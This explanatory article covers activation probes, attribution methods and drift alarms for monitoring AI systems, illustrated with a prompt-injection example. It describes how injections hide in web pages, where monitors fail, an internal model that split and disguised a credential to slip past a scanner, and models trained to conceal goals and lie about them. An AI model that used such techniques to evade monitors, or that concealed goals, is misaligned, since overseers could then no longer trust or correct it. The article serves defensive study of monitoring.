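# Monitoring AI systems by their internal signals: what attributions and activations can detect, and what false alarms cost

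## What these monitors read and how an alarm is judged

An internal-signal monitor measures a deployed AI model's computation as it runs, turns the measurements into a score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a set level. The usual alternative is a transcript monitor, which reads only text: the prompts and the model's written reasoning, commands and answers. A transcript monitor is generally another language model, and running one over every conversation is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models, and estimates that a transcript monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service. The internal signals that DeepMind's monitors use add almost nothing to the cost, because the model computes them anyway. The two approaches may also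 fail on different cases, since *Activation Monitoring* reports that the errors of simple internal monitors did not correlate with those of text classifiers.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant, a language model that can run commands and fetch web pages, to fix a failing test. The assistant fetches a page of documentation that contains a hidden instruction to upload the user's password file to a stranger's server. Security researchers call this attack an indirect prompt injection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how easily the instruction can be hidden, either as white text on a white background or in an HTML comment, which a browser does not display but which reaches the model if the software passes along the raw page. Such injections are rare on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed about 15,300 instances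 across 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly 13 per million, and some of those were defensive, planted by site owners against automated agents.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adjusts every token's vector, partly based on earlier tokens, so the vector for "it" may come to carry information about what "it" refers to. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

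An activation, also called a hidden state or a latent representation, is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Kramár and colleagues take one activation per token from a single layer near the middle of the model. If a web page has 2,000 tokens and each vector has 4,000 numbers, that makes eight million numbers, and a person would learn nothing from looking at any one of them.

### What there is to measure

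Attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. In the example, the parts of interest are the user's request and the web page, and the output is the upload command. As *AttriGuard* (2026) describes the normal case, the user's instruction is the main cause of an assistant's next action, while fetched material supplies evidence and details; under an injection, the fetched material becomes a decisive cause. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure this by leaving things out. Write P(Y | C) for the probability that the model assigns to action Y given everything in its context C. The contribution of a part X is then:

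Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Suppose the upload command has probability 0.6 with everything present, 0.5 with the user's request deleted, and 0.001 with the web page deleted. The request contributes log(0.6/0.5), about 0.2. The page contributes log(0.6/0.001), about 6.4, so the command depends almost entirely on the page.

This kind of dependence can also occur without an attack. An assistant that looks up a version number in the documentation has to depend on the documentation. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 cases in which the user had authorised an action, then moved one value the action needed from the user's request into the result of a legitimate tool. The action stayed the same, but the attribution score moved towards the attack side in all 24 cases.

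A monitor can also use the activations directly. This assumes that a model's activations differ depending on whether it has just processed an injected instruction or ordinary documentation. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained monitors of this kind on assistants that make several tool calls in a row. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, repeated the method on six open models. They read the activation at the last token before the assistant's reply begins, when the model has processed the page but has not yet acted. Their labels mark whether the model has just read injected text, not whether it then obeys. In their main test, the assistants carried out the attacker's task in only 9–30% of runs.

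Decision structure is the hardest signal to identify. It is the combination of internal components, concepts and inputs through which a model reached an output. In a subtler injection, the hidden text might ask the assistant to install a particular software package. Assistants install packages routinely, so the command looks normal, and the difference is in how the model arrived at it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) proposes using inputs known to be sound to find the normal reason for some regularity in a model's behaviour, then testing whether that reason still applies on each new input.

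A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Heuristic Arguments*, describes a procedure for carrying out the proposal. Researchers look for features of the activations that explain why the model performs well on reference data, then use those features alone to predict how well it will do on a new input. If the model does well on that input and the features don't explain why, it is succeeding for some other reason, and the monitor flags the case. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a rougher version of this among many other methods. They estimated how much the final yes-or-no answer would change if they altered each attention head (a component within a layer that carries information between tokens) and looked for unusual patterns in those estimates.

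### From signal to alarm

The monitor follows the same five steps whichever signal it uses. It captures the signal, scores it, combines the scores, compares the result with a threshold, and acts.

Capturing activations means copying numbers from a computation already under way. Attribution by leaving things out takes more computation, since the model has to process the context again for every part deleted. Kim and colleagues limit this extra computation by checking only actions with serious consequences, such as writing files, sending messages or executing code, and by running the deletions on a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B. The scores therefore describe how the smaller model responds to the page. The researchers rely on earlier work that found such scores carry over well between small and large models.

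The simplest way to score an activation is linear, multiplying each number in the vector by a weight fixed in advance and adding up the products. With attribution, the score can be the difference between the page's contribution and the request's.

The way a monitor combines its token scores affects both how much it misses and how often it raises false alarms. A page of 2,000 tokens yields 2,000 scores, and a hidden instruction may occupy only 20 of them. If those 20 tokens score 5 and all the others score 0, the average over the page is 0.05, which is too low to stand out. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is still 5. But taking a maximum also makes false alarms more likely on long texts, because any harmless stretch can trigger one. Kramár and colleagues measured both effects by burying requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts. A linear monitor that averaged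 over all tokens missed 99% of the requests and raised false alarms on 0.5% of ordinary long prompts. One that took the peak of a moving average missed under 2% of the requests but raised false alarms on nearly 14% of the ordinary prompts.

Some behaviour shows up only across several steps of a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that encountered a scanner for login credentials, split the credential into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled them when the program ran. Because each step can pass inspection in a case like this, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions.

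The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The developer decides what happens next. The monitor may only log the case, or it may escalate it to a slower reviewer, refuse the request or pause the session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed product very similar to the running example. What Anthropic calls a prompt-injection probe scans fetched pages and command output before the coding assistant receives them, and adds a warning to the assistant's context if it raises an alarm. (It is unclear from the post whether this probe uses activations or text.) A separate transcript monitor blocks dangerous actions, and after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system hands over to a person. OpenAI's monitor, which may or may not use internal signals, can pause a session and alert the user, who resumes the work if the alarm was false.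 A mistaken warning does little harm, but a mistaken pause in the middle of a long task is much more disruptive, so the developer has to consider how the system responds to an alarm when choosing the threshold.

### Probes and anomaly detectors

Developers can arrive at the scoring rule in two ways. One is to train a probe, a small classifier, on activations from labelled examples, some showing the behaviour they want to catch and some not. Training finds the weights that best separate the two groups. For the coding assistant, developers would collect many pages with injections and many without.

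An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm. Developers fit it to normal operation only, and it scores how far a new case departs from that. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used for this purpose:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the vector for the new case, μ is the average vector over the normal cases, and Σ describes how much the normal cases vary and which of their numbers vary together. If each case is a single number instead of a vector, the distance is the number of standard deviations between the new case and the average. For example, if normal cases average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a new case at 16 has a distance of 3.

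A probe is limited by its developers' idea of what harm will look like, and it may learn some accidental difference between the two groups of examples. An anomaly detector could in principle catch an attack nobody had anticipated, but it will also tend to flag users who work in a programming language missing from the reference data. Johnston and colleagues found that their detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none did so across all the models and tasks they tried.

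### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose a monitor has scored 20 fetched pages, of which four contain a hidden instruction. The scores are invented.

| Pages | Scores |
|---|---|
| Unsafe (4) | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Harmless (16) | 0.90, 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.30, 0.28, 0.25, 0.22, 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 |

With the threshold at 0.65, the monitor raises five alarms, three on unsafe pages and two on harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that raise an alarm, here three of four, or 75%. Papers also call it recall or the true positive rate, and many report the remaining 25% as the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, two of 16, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of alarms that concern unsafe cases, three of five, or 60%. People fairly often confuse precision with the false positive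 rate, but precision is calculated by dividing by the number of alarms, while the false positive rate is calculated by dividing by the number of harmless cases.

Moving the threshold changes all of these:

| Threshold | Unsafe pages flagged | Harmless pages flagged | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 16 | 50% | 6% | 67% | 0.89 |
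| 0.65 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 16 | 75% | 12.5% | 60% | 0.89 |
| 0.38 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 16 | 100% | 25% | 50% | 0.89 |

The last column stays the same because AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random harmless one. Four unsafe and 16 harmless pages make 64 pairs. The unsafe page at 0.95 outscores all 16 harmless pages, the one at 0.85 outscores 15, the one at 0.70 outscores 14, and the one at 0.40 outscores 12. The unsafe page scores higher in 57 of the 64 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold changes.

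The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe. In the table it is 20%, which is far higher than a real assistant is likely to encounter. Precision falls steeply as unsafe cases become rarer, even if the monitor stays the same.

Kale and Vishwanath's results show that a probe can rank cases well and still raise many false alarms. In the standard test for injection probes, where the harmless cases are other moments from the same attacked conversations, probes trained the usual way reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. Kale and Vishwanath then gave the probes harmless notices laid out in the same format as an injection. In applications the probes had seen in training, the median probe flagged 98% of these notices at the default threshold of 0.5. At a stricter threshold, which flagged only 1% of normal tool outputs in those applications, the median probe flagged 22% of the notices.

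AUROC also depends on which harmless cases the attacks are compared with. When Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection, the median AUROC of the usual probes fell from 0.99 to 0.87.

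## Deciding what the monitor should detect

Building a monitor starts with deciding which change should raise an alarm. Otherwise, a probe meant to detect injections may flag harmless notices because they share the same layout. There are roughly four candidates: inputs that have shifted away from what the model usually receives, outputs that look normal but that the model produced for a different reason, known harmful requests or behaviours, and alterations somebody has made to the model or the software around it. One event can fall under several of these. The hidden upload instruction in the coding example is an unusual input, gives the assistant a new reason to act, and leads to a known harm.

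### Four kinds of change

Inputs can shift without an attacker, as when a coding assistant's users take up a new programming language. An anomaly detector is suited to detecting such shifts, but it can't distinguish dangerous new inputs from harmless ones, and it will miss an attack whose activations resemble those from ordinary work.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests the case of a normal output with a different cause, using pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base. The model fetches a pull request and accepts or rejects it. In one version, the contributor's notes contain an injected instruction to accept. The monitor needs to detect whether the model would have rejected the same code without the instruction. Attribution suits this case because deleting the instruction and running the model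 again comes close to testing this directly. Comparing decision structures might also work. Neither method can show whether the text should have influenced the decision.

Where developers know the harmful behaviour in advance, they can collect examples and train a probe. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one AI agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a software-release credential, that the second agent's operator had told it never to share. Raghav's probe scores each of the second agent's replies before the agent writes it. *PRISM* (2026) points out that this approach is limited because a probe returns a score or label for a property defined beforehand, while the instructions that reach an agent through documents and tools are open-ended.

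Raghav's probe also had trouble telling forbidden disclosures from allowed ones. Right after the agent had read the secret, 97–100% of disclosures crossed the alarm threshold, whether the operator had forbidden or allowed them. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) addressed this problem by building every task in two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy, so that the same action is allowed in one and forbidden in the other. Their probe, trained on both versions, flagged 84–98% of the violations and 7–14% of the authorised actions.

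An altered model can process the same text differently from the original. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a tool that describes activations in words, using copies of a model trained to conceal a secret word. For the same text, the tool gave a different description for each of three copies. The natural signal for detecting such changes is the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's on identical inputs. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used this difference to recover both the secret word and the habit of concealing it. But for models that fine-tuning had made misaligned, the descriptions were mostly about the text's genre and format and rarely revealed the misbehaviour.

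Testers may also never trigger the altered behaviour. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having that goal. A probe for false statements flagged 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers and 2% of those made to free users, with a false positive rate of 2% for both groups. The model behaved normally with free users, so its denials to them were arguably not lies, but a tester with a free account would have learned nothing about the hidden goal.

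A monitor may stop working when the surrounding software changes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that shortening the prompt around a question cut one probe's recall by 23.7 percentage points, even though the model was the same.

### Why an anomaly is not the same as harm

Suppose an anomaly detector flags 1% of fetched pages as unusual, and 13 pages in a million carry an injection, the rate researchers found on the open web. Even if the detector flags every injected page, only 13 of the 10,000 pages it flags in each million are injected, or about one in 770.

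A probe trained on real attacks may only be detecting anomalies. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to recognise web pages on which an attacker had placed a malicious banner. It reached an AUROC of 0.998 against clean pages. The researchers then replaced the banner's text with gibberish, keeping its length, font, colour and position. The probe separated these pages from clean ones about as well, and the researchers could not show that it scored malicious banners higher than gibberish ones. For attacks hidden in the page's text or in tool results, a classifier that used only four numbers, including how much longer the prompt had become, scored 1.0, while the probes scored 0.71 and 0.77. Li and colleagues had only 20 test sequences, so they don't conclude that the banner probe ignores content, but its AUROC is not enough to establish that it detects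 malice.

Harm can also occur without much of an anomaly. Each pair of tasks in Fayyazi and colleagues' work involves the same task and the same action, which is permitted in one case and forbidden in the other. A detector fitted to ordinary work might not flag either case as unusual.

### Eight choices to fix before testing

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, proposes an "Operational Validity Contract", a list of eight fields that developers fill in before they test a monitor. For the coding assistant, it might look like this:

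| Field | What it fixes | Choice for the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The property or event to predict | The assistant carries out an instruction hidden in fetched material |
| Observability | What a text monitor may see at the same moment | System prompt, user's request, earlier commands and their output, fetched page |
| Identity | What must not appear in both training and test data | The same user task, repository or injection wording |
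| Timing | When the monitor takes its reading | After the page enters the context, before the next command |
| Unit | What one alarm is counted against | One whole task, from request to finished fix |
| Comparator | The rival that activations have to beat | A text classifier trained on the same labels, and a prompted language model |
| Calibration | The separate cases and the rule that set the threshold | Recent harmless tasks, reserved for this purpose |
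| Cost | What it takes to run the monitor and answer its alarms | Computing time, memory, reviewers' time, interrupted tasks |

Changing any of these fields changes what the test measures. For example, a developer could set the target as "the page contains an injection" instead of "the assistant will obey the injection". At the rates of obedience in Kale and Vishwanath's main test, even a perfect detector of injected text would raise at least 70% of its alarms on injections the assistant would not obey.

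Tracking each request's identity guards against testing a monitor on requests it has memorised. In one published dataset that Gao reused, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set.

In Raghav's experiment, the probe predicted leaks much better when they were imminent. On Qwen3-32B, an open model, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 in development tests at predicting whether the agent was about to leak the secret in its next reply or tool call. One call earlier, it reached 0.75. At predicting whether the agent would ever leak the secret, it reached 0.53, close to chance. This probe won't give a developer enough warning to call in a person.

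Whether alarms are counted per call or per episode matters as much. Raghav set the threshold so that about 5% of harmless calls would raise an alarm. The episodes in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 scored calls, and 59% of these episodes had at least one alarm. If every alarm stops the agent, the monitor interrupts more than half of the harmless episodes.

Calibration and the cost of false alarms are easy to leave vague. Gao found that thresholds meant to hold the false-alarm rate to 10% produced rates of 18.7–20% on one set of test tasks. Gao did not measure what human review or blocked actions would cost.

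### Three levels of claim

Gao separates three claims that a developer might make about a monitor, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the activations contain the information, which Gao calls representation accessibility. To support this claim, a probe that the developer stopped adjusting before the test has to rank new cases well. Most papers that report just a high AUROC support only this claim.

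The next is restricted predictive value, meaning that activations improve on the predictions a competent text monitor could make at the same moment. The developer has to run that text monitor and show that the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The estimate of chance has to treat related cases as a group, since ten attempts at one task provide less evidence than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

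The strongest claim is that the monitor is a valid alarm policy. This requires a rule for combining scores over the alarm unit, a threshold set on independent data, enough unsafe test cases to estimate the detection rate, and false alarm rates that hold on the test data. The developer also has to declare what an alarm costs. None of the four applications Gao examined qualified. Two reached the middle level, and two stayed at the lowest. A valid alarm policy doesn't establish that acting on the alarms does any good, which Gao treats as a separate question.

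### Can activations add anything to the text?

There is a simple argument that they can't. Let O be everything the model has received up to the moment of reading, and let f be the fixed computation that turns it into activations A, so that A = f(O). Let Y be the event to predict. Then:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that someone who already has O learns nothing more about Y from A, because O determines A. Any alarm rule h that uses activations is also a rule that uses the input, since h(A) = h(f(O)). The best possible text monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible activation monitor.

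This is correct, but it assumes a reader with unlimited computation and training data. The rule h(f(O)) includes the monitored model's own computation up to the layer the probe reads. A small text classifier would have to learn the useful parts of that computation from labelled examples, while a probe can use their results directly. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Gao found that copying one layer's activations added no measurable delay to a single request and 0.067% to a batch of eight, not counting the probe's own calculation.

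The argument also applies only when the text monitor has access to everything that shaped the activations. Often some of this is missing, which may include the system prompt or the identity of the model that wrote the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models with different hidden goals and had both deny having the same goal, so one model was lying and the other was honest. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts were structurally identical, but a probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

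Text and activations share a limit, because the outcome may still be partly undecided when the monitor reads them. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed tasks up to the point where an agent first reads an injection, then let it continue from there several times. When Qwen3-8B acted without writing out its reasoning, 91% of the variation in whether it obeyed the injection was already fixed at that point. With reasoning on, the figure was 62%. The rest depended on random choices the model made later as it wrote, which no monitor could have predicted from the earlier reading. The same randomness makes test labels less reliable, since two runs of the same task with reasoning on disagreed in up to 35% of cases.

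### Probes and text classifiers at the same moment

How much real text monitors lose by being limited has to be measured. A fair comparison gives both monitors the same information at the same moment and trains both on the same labels. In Raghav's experiment, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on the Qwen3-32B test episodes. A commercial language model, prompted but not trained for the task, had 0.75. A simple classifier trained on the same calls as the probe, which weighs which words appear and ignores their order, had 0.96. Most of the probe's advantage over the prompted model therefore came from labelled training, and very little came from activations.

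Other researchers who trained a text classifier for comparison also found small differences:

| Comparison | Moment of reading | Probe's lead over trained text classifier (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Raghav, Qwen3-32B, new scenarios | Before the reply or tool call | +0.035 |
| Raghav, gpt-oss-20b, new scenarios | Before the reply or tool call | +0.043 |
| Fayyazi and colleagues | Right after the agent reads the deciding fact | +0.034 |
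| Fayyazi and colleagues | After the agent's reasoning, before the action | +0.007 |
| Jia and colleagues, five settings | First 20% of the reasoning | −0.07 to +0.03 |

The probe's early lead in Fayyazi and colleagues' study has little practical value, because its AUROC at that point was only 0.58. It reached 0.94 just before the action, but by then the agent had written out its plan, and a language model reading that plan did slightly better. Activations were more useful when the researchers pressed agents not to mention permissions in their reasoning. They then beat a monitor that read the reasoning by 0.16 at predicting whether an agent's final report would be false. *Why2Speak* (2026) also reports that probes do substantially better than a text classifier once a model has reasoned, but the classifier learned from the prompt alone, so the probes may have led only because it had no access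 to the reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report that probes detected sabotage by coding agents better than prompted language models did, with AUROCs of 0.987 against 0.977 on one benchmark and 0.980 against 0.976 on another. The gap was much wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where their best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. The gap at this low false positive rate is more relevant to an alarm, though the researchers set the thresholds on the test data. The comparison also favours the probes because the prompted models had no task-specific training and were not given the agent's reasoning or system prompt.

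Oldfield and colleagues asked whether a monitor needs the original activations. They fed the same conversations back through the model with changed formatting or an added system prompt, then trained monitors on the altered activations to predict whether a user's hint had changed the model's original answer. Across four models, these monitors reached AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for monitors trained on the original activations. The original activations often helped more when rewording the question changed whether the hint had made a difference.

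This suggests that a developer with labelled examples should first build the text classifier, which takes less compute, and then see what a probe adds. The case for using activations is stronger when the text can't settle the matter, but the evidence there is mixed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work on seven kinds of lie, in which every detector did worst on lies that the transcript alone could not reveal. Hollinsworth and colleagues did better with a probe, which reached AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of eight models trained to hide a goal. But they did about as well by asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This much simpler method had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe.

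## Tracking which inputs drive a model's decisions

To set up an attribution monitor, the developer records how much each input normally contributes to the model's decisions. The monitor raises an alarm when that pattern changes, so it needs no labelled examples of harm. Cloud companies already run such monitors on tabular models, which predict from a fixed set of columns. A loan model, for example, might use an applicant's income, debts and age to predict whether they will repay. Language models are harder to monitor this way because the inputs change from prompt to prompt.

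### How to compute an attribution

Deleting parts of the input one at a time, as CausalArmor does, takes one extra run of the model for every part.

Gradient times input is cheaper. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output F changes when input xᵢ changes slightly, and the method multiplies it by the input's value:

Aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores for all the inputs. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose a fraud model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a payment grows from zero to €1,000, then stays flat. For a payment of €2,000, the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though the size of the payment is the whole reason for the high score.

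Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a reference input x′, such as a payment of zero, and averaging the gradients on the way to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. In the fraud example, the gradient is 0.001 per euro for the first half of the path and zero for the second, so it averages 0.0005. Multiplying this by €2,000 gives an attribution of 1, the full score. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the reference. Software approximates the integral in steps, and each step needs a forward and backward pass, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation as gradient times input.

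Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe the version for models. It reveals the features one at a time, credits each with the change it causes in the expected output, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

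The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Twenty features have more than a million subsets. Sampling some of them gives an approximation, but Lundberg and colleagues estimated that their experiments on one kidney-disease dataset would still have taken almost two days of processor time. Their method, TreeExplainer, computes exact values quickly but only works for models built from decision trees. Software and papers that use these values generally call them SHAP values.

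The methods can give different answers for the same output. Take a model that computes F = a²b, with both inputs equal to 1 and a reference of zero:

| Method | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one input | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All of these answers are valid. The output is more sensitive to a because the model squares it, and the two gradient methods reflect that. Shapley values only compare having an input with not having it, and the output needs both inputs equally. A monitor therefore has to use the same method and reference for live requests as for its records of normal behaviour. Otherwise, a software update that changes either one could look like a change in the model.

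Some methods are also poor at tracking changes in how much a model depends on a feature. Lundberg and colleagues examined an older technique for decision trees that considers only one order of features, and found that a feature's score could fall after they altered the model to depend on it more.

### Monitoring tabular models

Developers would prefer to monitor accuracy directly, but the true outcomes often arrive too late. A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes how Google used attributions in the meantime to monitor models that recommend content to billions of users. In October 2019, an engineer received an alert that one feature had become much less important. Another team produced that feature, and a change to its infrastructure had left the feature missing for many cases. After the engineer retrained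 the model, it relied on two other features instead, and its accuracy recovered.

In this case, an attribution alarm caught a real failure in a live system. But the account is a success story from a company's product announcement, and it doesn't include the number of false alarms.

Google's product averages the absolute attribution of each feature over a period and compares the result with training. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, took a different approach, comparing the order of the features. Amazon's system logs the model's inputs and outputs, analyses them in hourly batches, and ranks the features by their SHAP values. It then compares this ranking with the one from training using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search engines:

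NDCG = DCG / iDCG

DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

iDCG = Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

In both sums, i is a position in the ranking and a is a feature's attribution in training. DCG takes the features in their live order, f′, and iDCG takes them in their training order, f. The score is 1 when the two orders match, and it falls when a feature that mattered in training slips down the live ranking, because the divisor grows with each position.

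Suppose the loan model's training attributions were 0.6 for income, 0.3 for debts and 0.1 for age:

| Live order | DCG | NDCG | Alert below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, age | 0.839 | 1.00 | No |
| Income, age, debts | 0.813 | 0.97 | No |
| Debts, income, age | 0.729 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Age, debts, income | 0.589 | 0.70 | Yes |

AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* confirms the alert level of 0.90. In its example, a college admissions model scores 0.69 when the ranking of its three features reverses. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists the same measure for attribution drift, as a preview feature.

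The formula uses only the order of the live attributions, so it misses changes in size that leave the order intact. If income's attribution fell from 0.6 to 0.31 while debts stayed at 0.30, the model would depend about half as much on its most important feature, but the NDCG would still be 1. Google's comparison of averages would show a drop of 0.29. The broken feature in the recommendation system would have triggered Amazon's alert only if it had fallen below other features in the ranking.

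When Amazon's system raises an alert, the log contains one combined score for each predicted label and doesn't name the features whose attributions changed, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*. AWS's documentation doesn't give a false positive rate for the 0.90 threshold, so customers would have to measure it on their own data.

Nigenda and colleagues tested how often their alarms were right when monitoring bias, meaning differences in outcomes between social groups. With about 200 cases, the alarms were correct more than 80% of the time when bias was either absent or severe. With about 2,000, they were almost always correct. These figures give an idea of how much traffic a monitor of averages may need, though they don't directly measure the accuracy of attribution alarms.

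Amazon has since stopped developing Model Monitor. It closed the product to new customers on 30 July 2026, and AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* directs users to open-source tools. AWS says these tools can detect attribution drift, but its instructions cover only data quality, accuracy and bias.

### What attributions reveal that accuracy hides

The best-known demonstration of attribution monitoring is a hospital test by Lundberg and colleagues. The full dataset had 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. They trained a model on one year of records to predict how long a procedure would last, then simulated three years of use. Two-thirds of the way through the simulation, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common data error. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the attribution plot for room 6 changed abruptly when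 the swap began.

The same plots also showed two problems that nobody had introduced on purpose. A spike in the feature for general anaesthesia came from a temporary fault in the configuration of the hospital's records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, gradually went from reducing the model's error to increasing it, because new technology and staffing changed how long the treatment took.

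Unlike the other monitors, these plots attribute the model's error instead of its prediction, so the hospital has to know how long each procedure actually took. The hospital has that information the same day, but when a coding assistant follows a hidden instruction, the equivalent information might not arrive until somebody discovers the theft.

Mougan Navarro's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), covers monitoring a model before the outcomes are known. It compares the distribution of attributions in training with the distribution on new data, and calls a change between them explanation shift. This comparison can detect changes that don't affect a feature's average attribution. For example, if a feature contributed 0.3 to every decision in training, and now contributes 0.6 to half of decisions and nothing to the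 rest, its average and rank are unchanged.

One way to compare two distributions is to train a second classifier to tell them apart. Mougan Navarro uses this method to check whether a model treats two social groups equally. If the classifier can predict a person's group from the attributions alone better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5), the model is reaching its decisions about the two groups differently.

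The thesis reports that explanation shift is a more sensitive indicator of changes in a model's behaviour than shifts in the data. This sensitivity helps find problems early, but it can also cause more alarms about harmless changes.

### Stable attributions in a failing model

Attributions can also stay the same while a model gets worse. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested this by training two kinds of tree-based model on one synthetic and four real datasets. They then shifted the test data, usually by adding random noise, and used TreeExplainer to compare each model's most important features before and after the shift.

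On the synthetic data, one model's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, but its top five features kept the same order. Attributions did change in other tests. When stronger noise reduced a model's AUROC on crime data from 0.90 to 0.81, only one of its top three features stayed in the top three.

The most worrying result came from COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend. Zafar and colleagues shifted the values for age and race, then measured the prediction model's false positive rate, which is the share of defendants who did not reoffend that the model wrongly predicted would reoffend. The rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group. The attributions stayed largely stable, and age wasn't among the top five features before or after the shift.

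Stable attributions shouldn't count as a miss when a change in the data doesn't hurt the model's performance. On a survey of consumer spending, milder noise left both the attributions and the AUROC almost unchanged. An alarm would have alerted the operator to a change that barely affected performance.

Zafar and colleagues' answer is to combine several checks. Their framework, FMMO, raises an alarm if any one of them detects a change:

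- whether the set of most important features has changed, or their order, either in TreeExplainer's values or in a simple decision tree trained to imitate the model
- whether a classifier can tell the new inputs from the old ones
- whether the model's confidence in its predictions suggests that its accuracy has fallen

Zafar and colleagues tested FMMO on 22 cases, and it raised an alarm in all of them. But every case involved shifted data, so a monitor that always raises an alarm would have scored just as well. They acknowledge that the framework may produce too many false alarms and still needs tests on unshifted data. Combining checks this way increases false alarms. Four independent checks that each flag 5% of harmless periods would together flag about 19%.

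### Harmful and harmless changes look alike

Even a reliable drift alarm shows only that the model now depends on different inputs. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* lists the usual causes, including changes in how a company logs its data, seasonal changes in who uses the service, and updates to another model that supplies a feature. Some of these damage the model, while others are normal changes over time.

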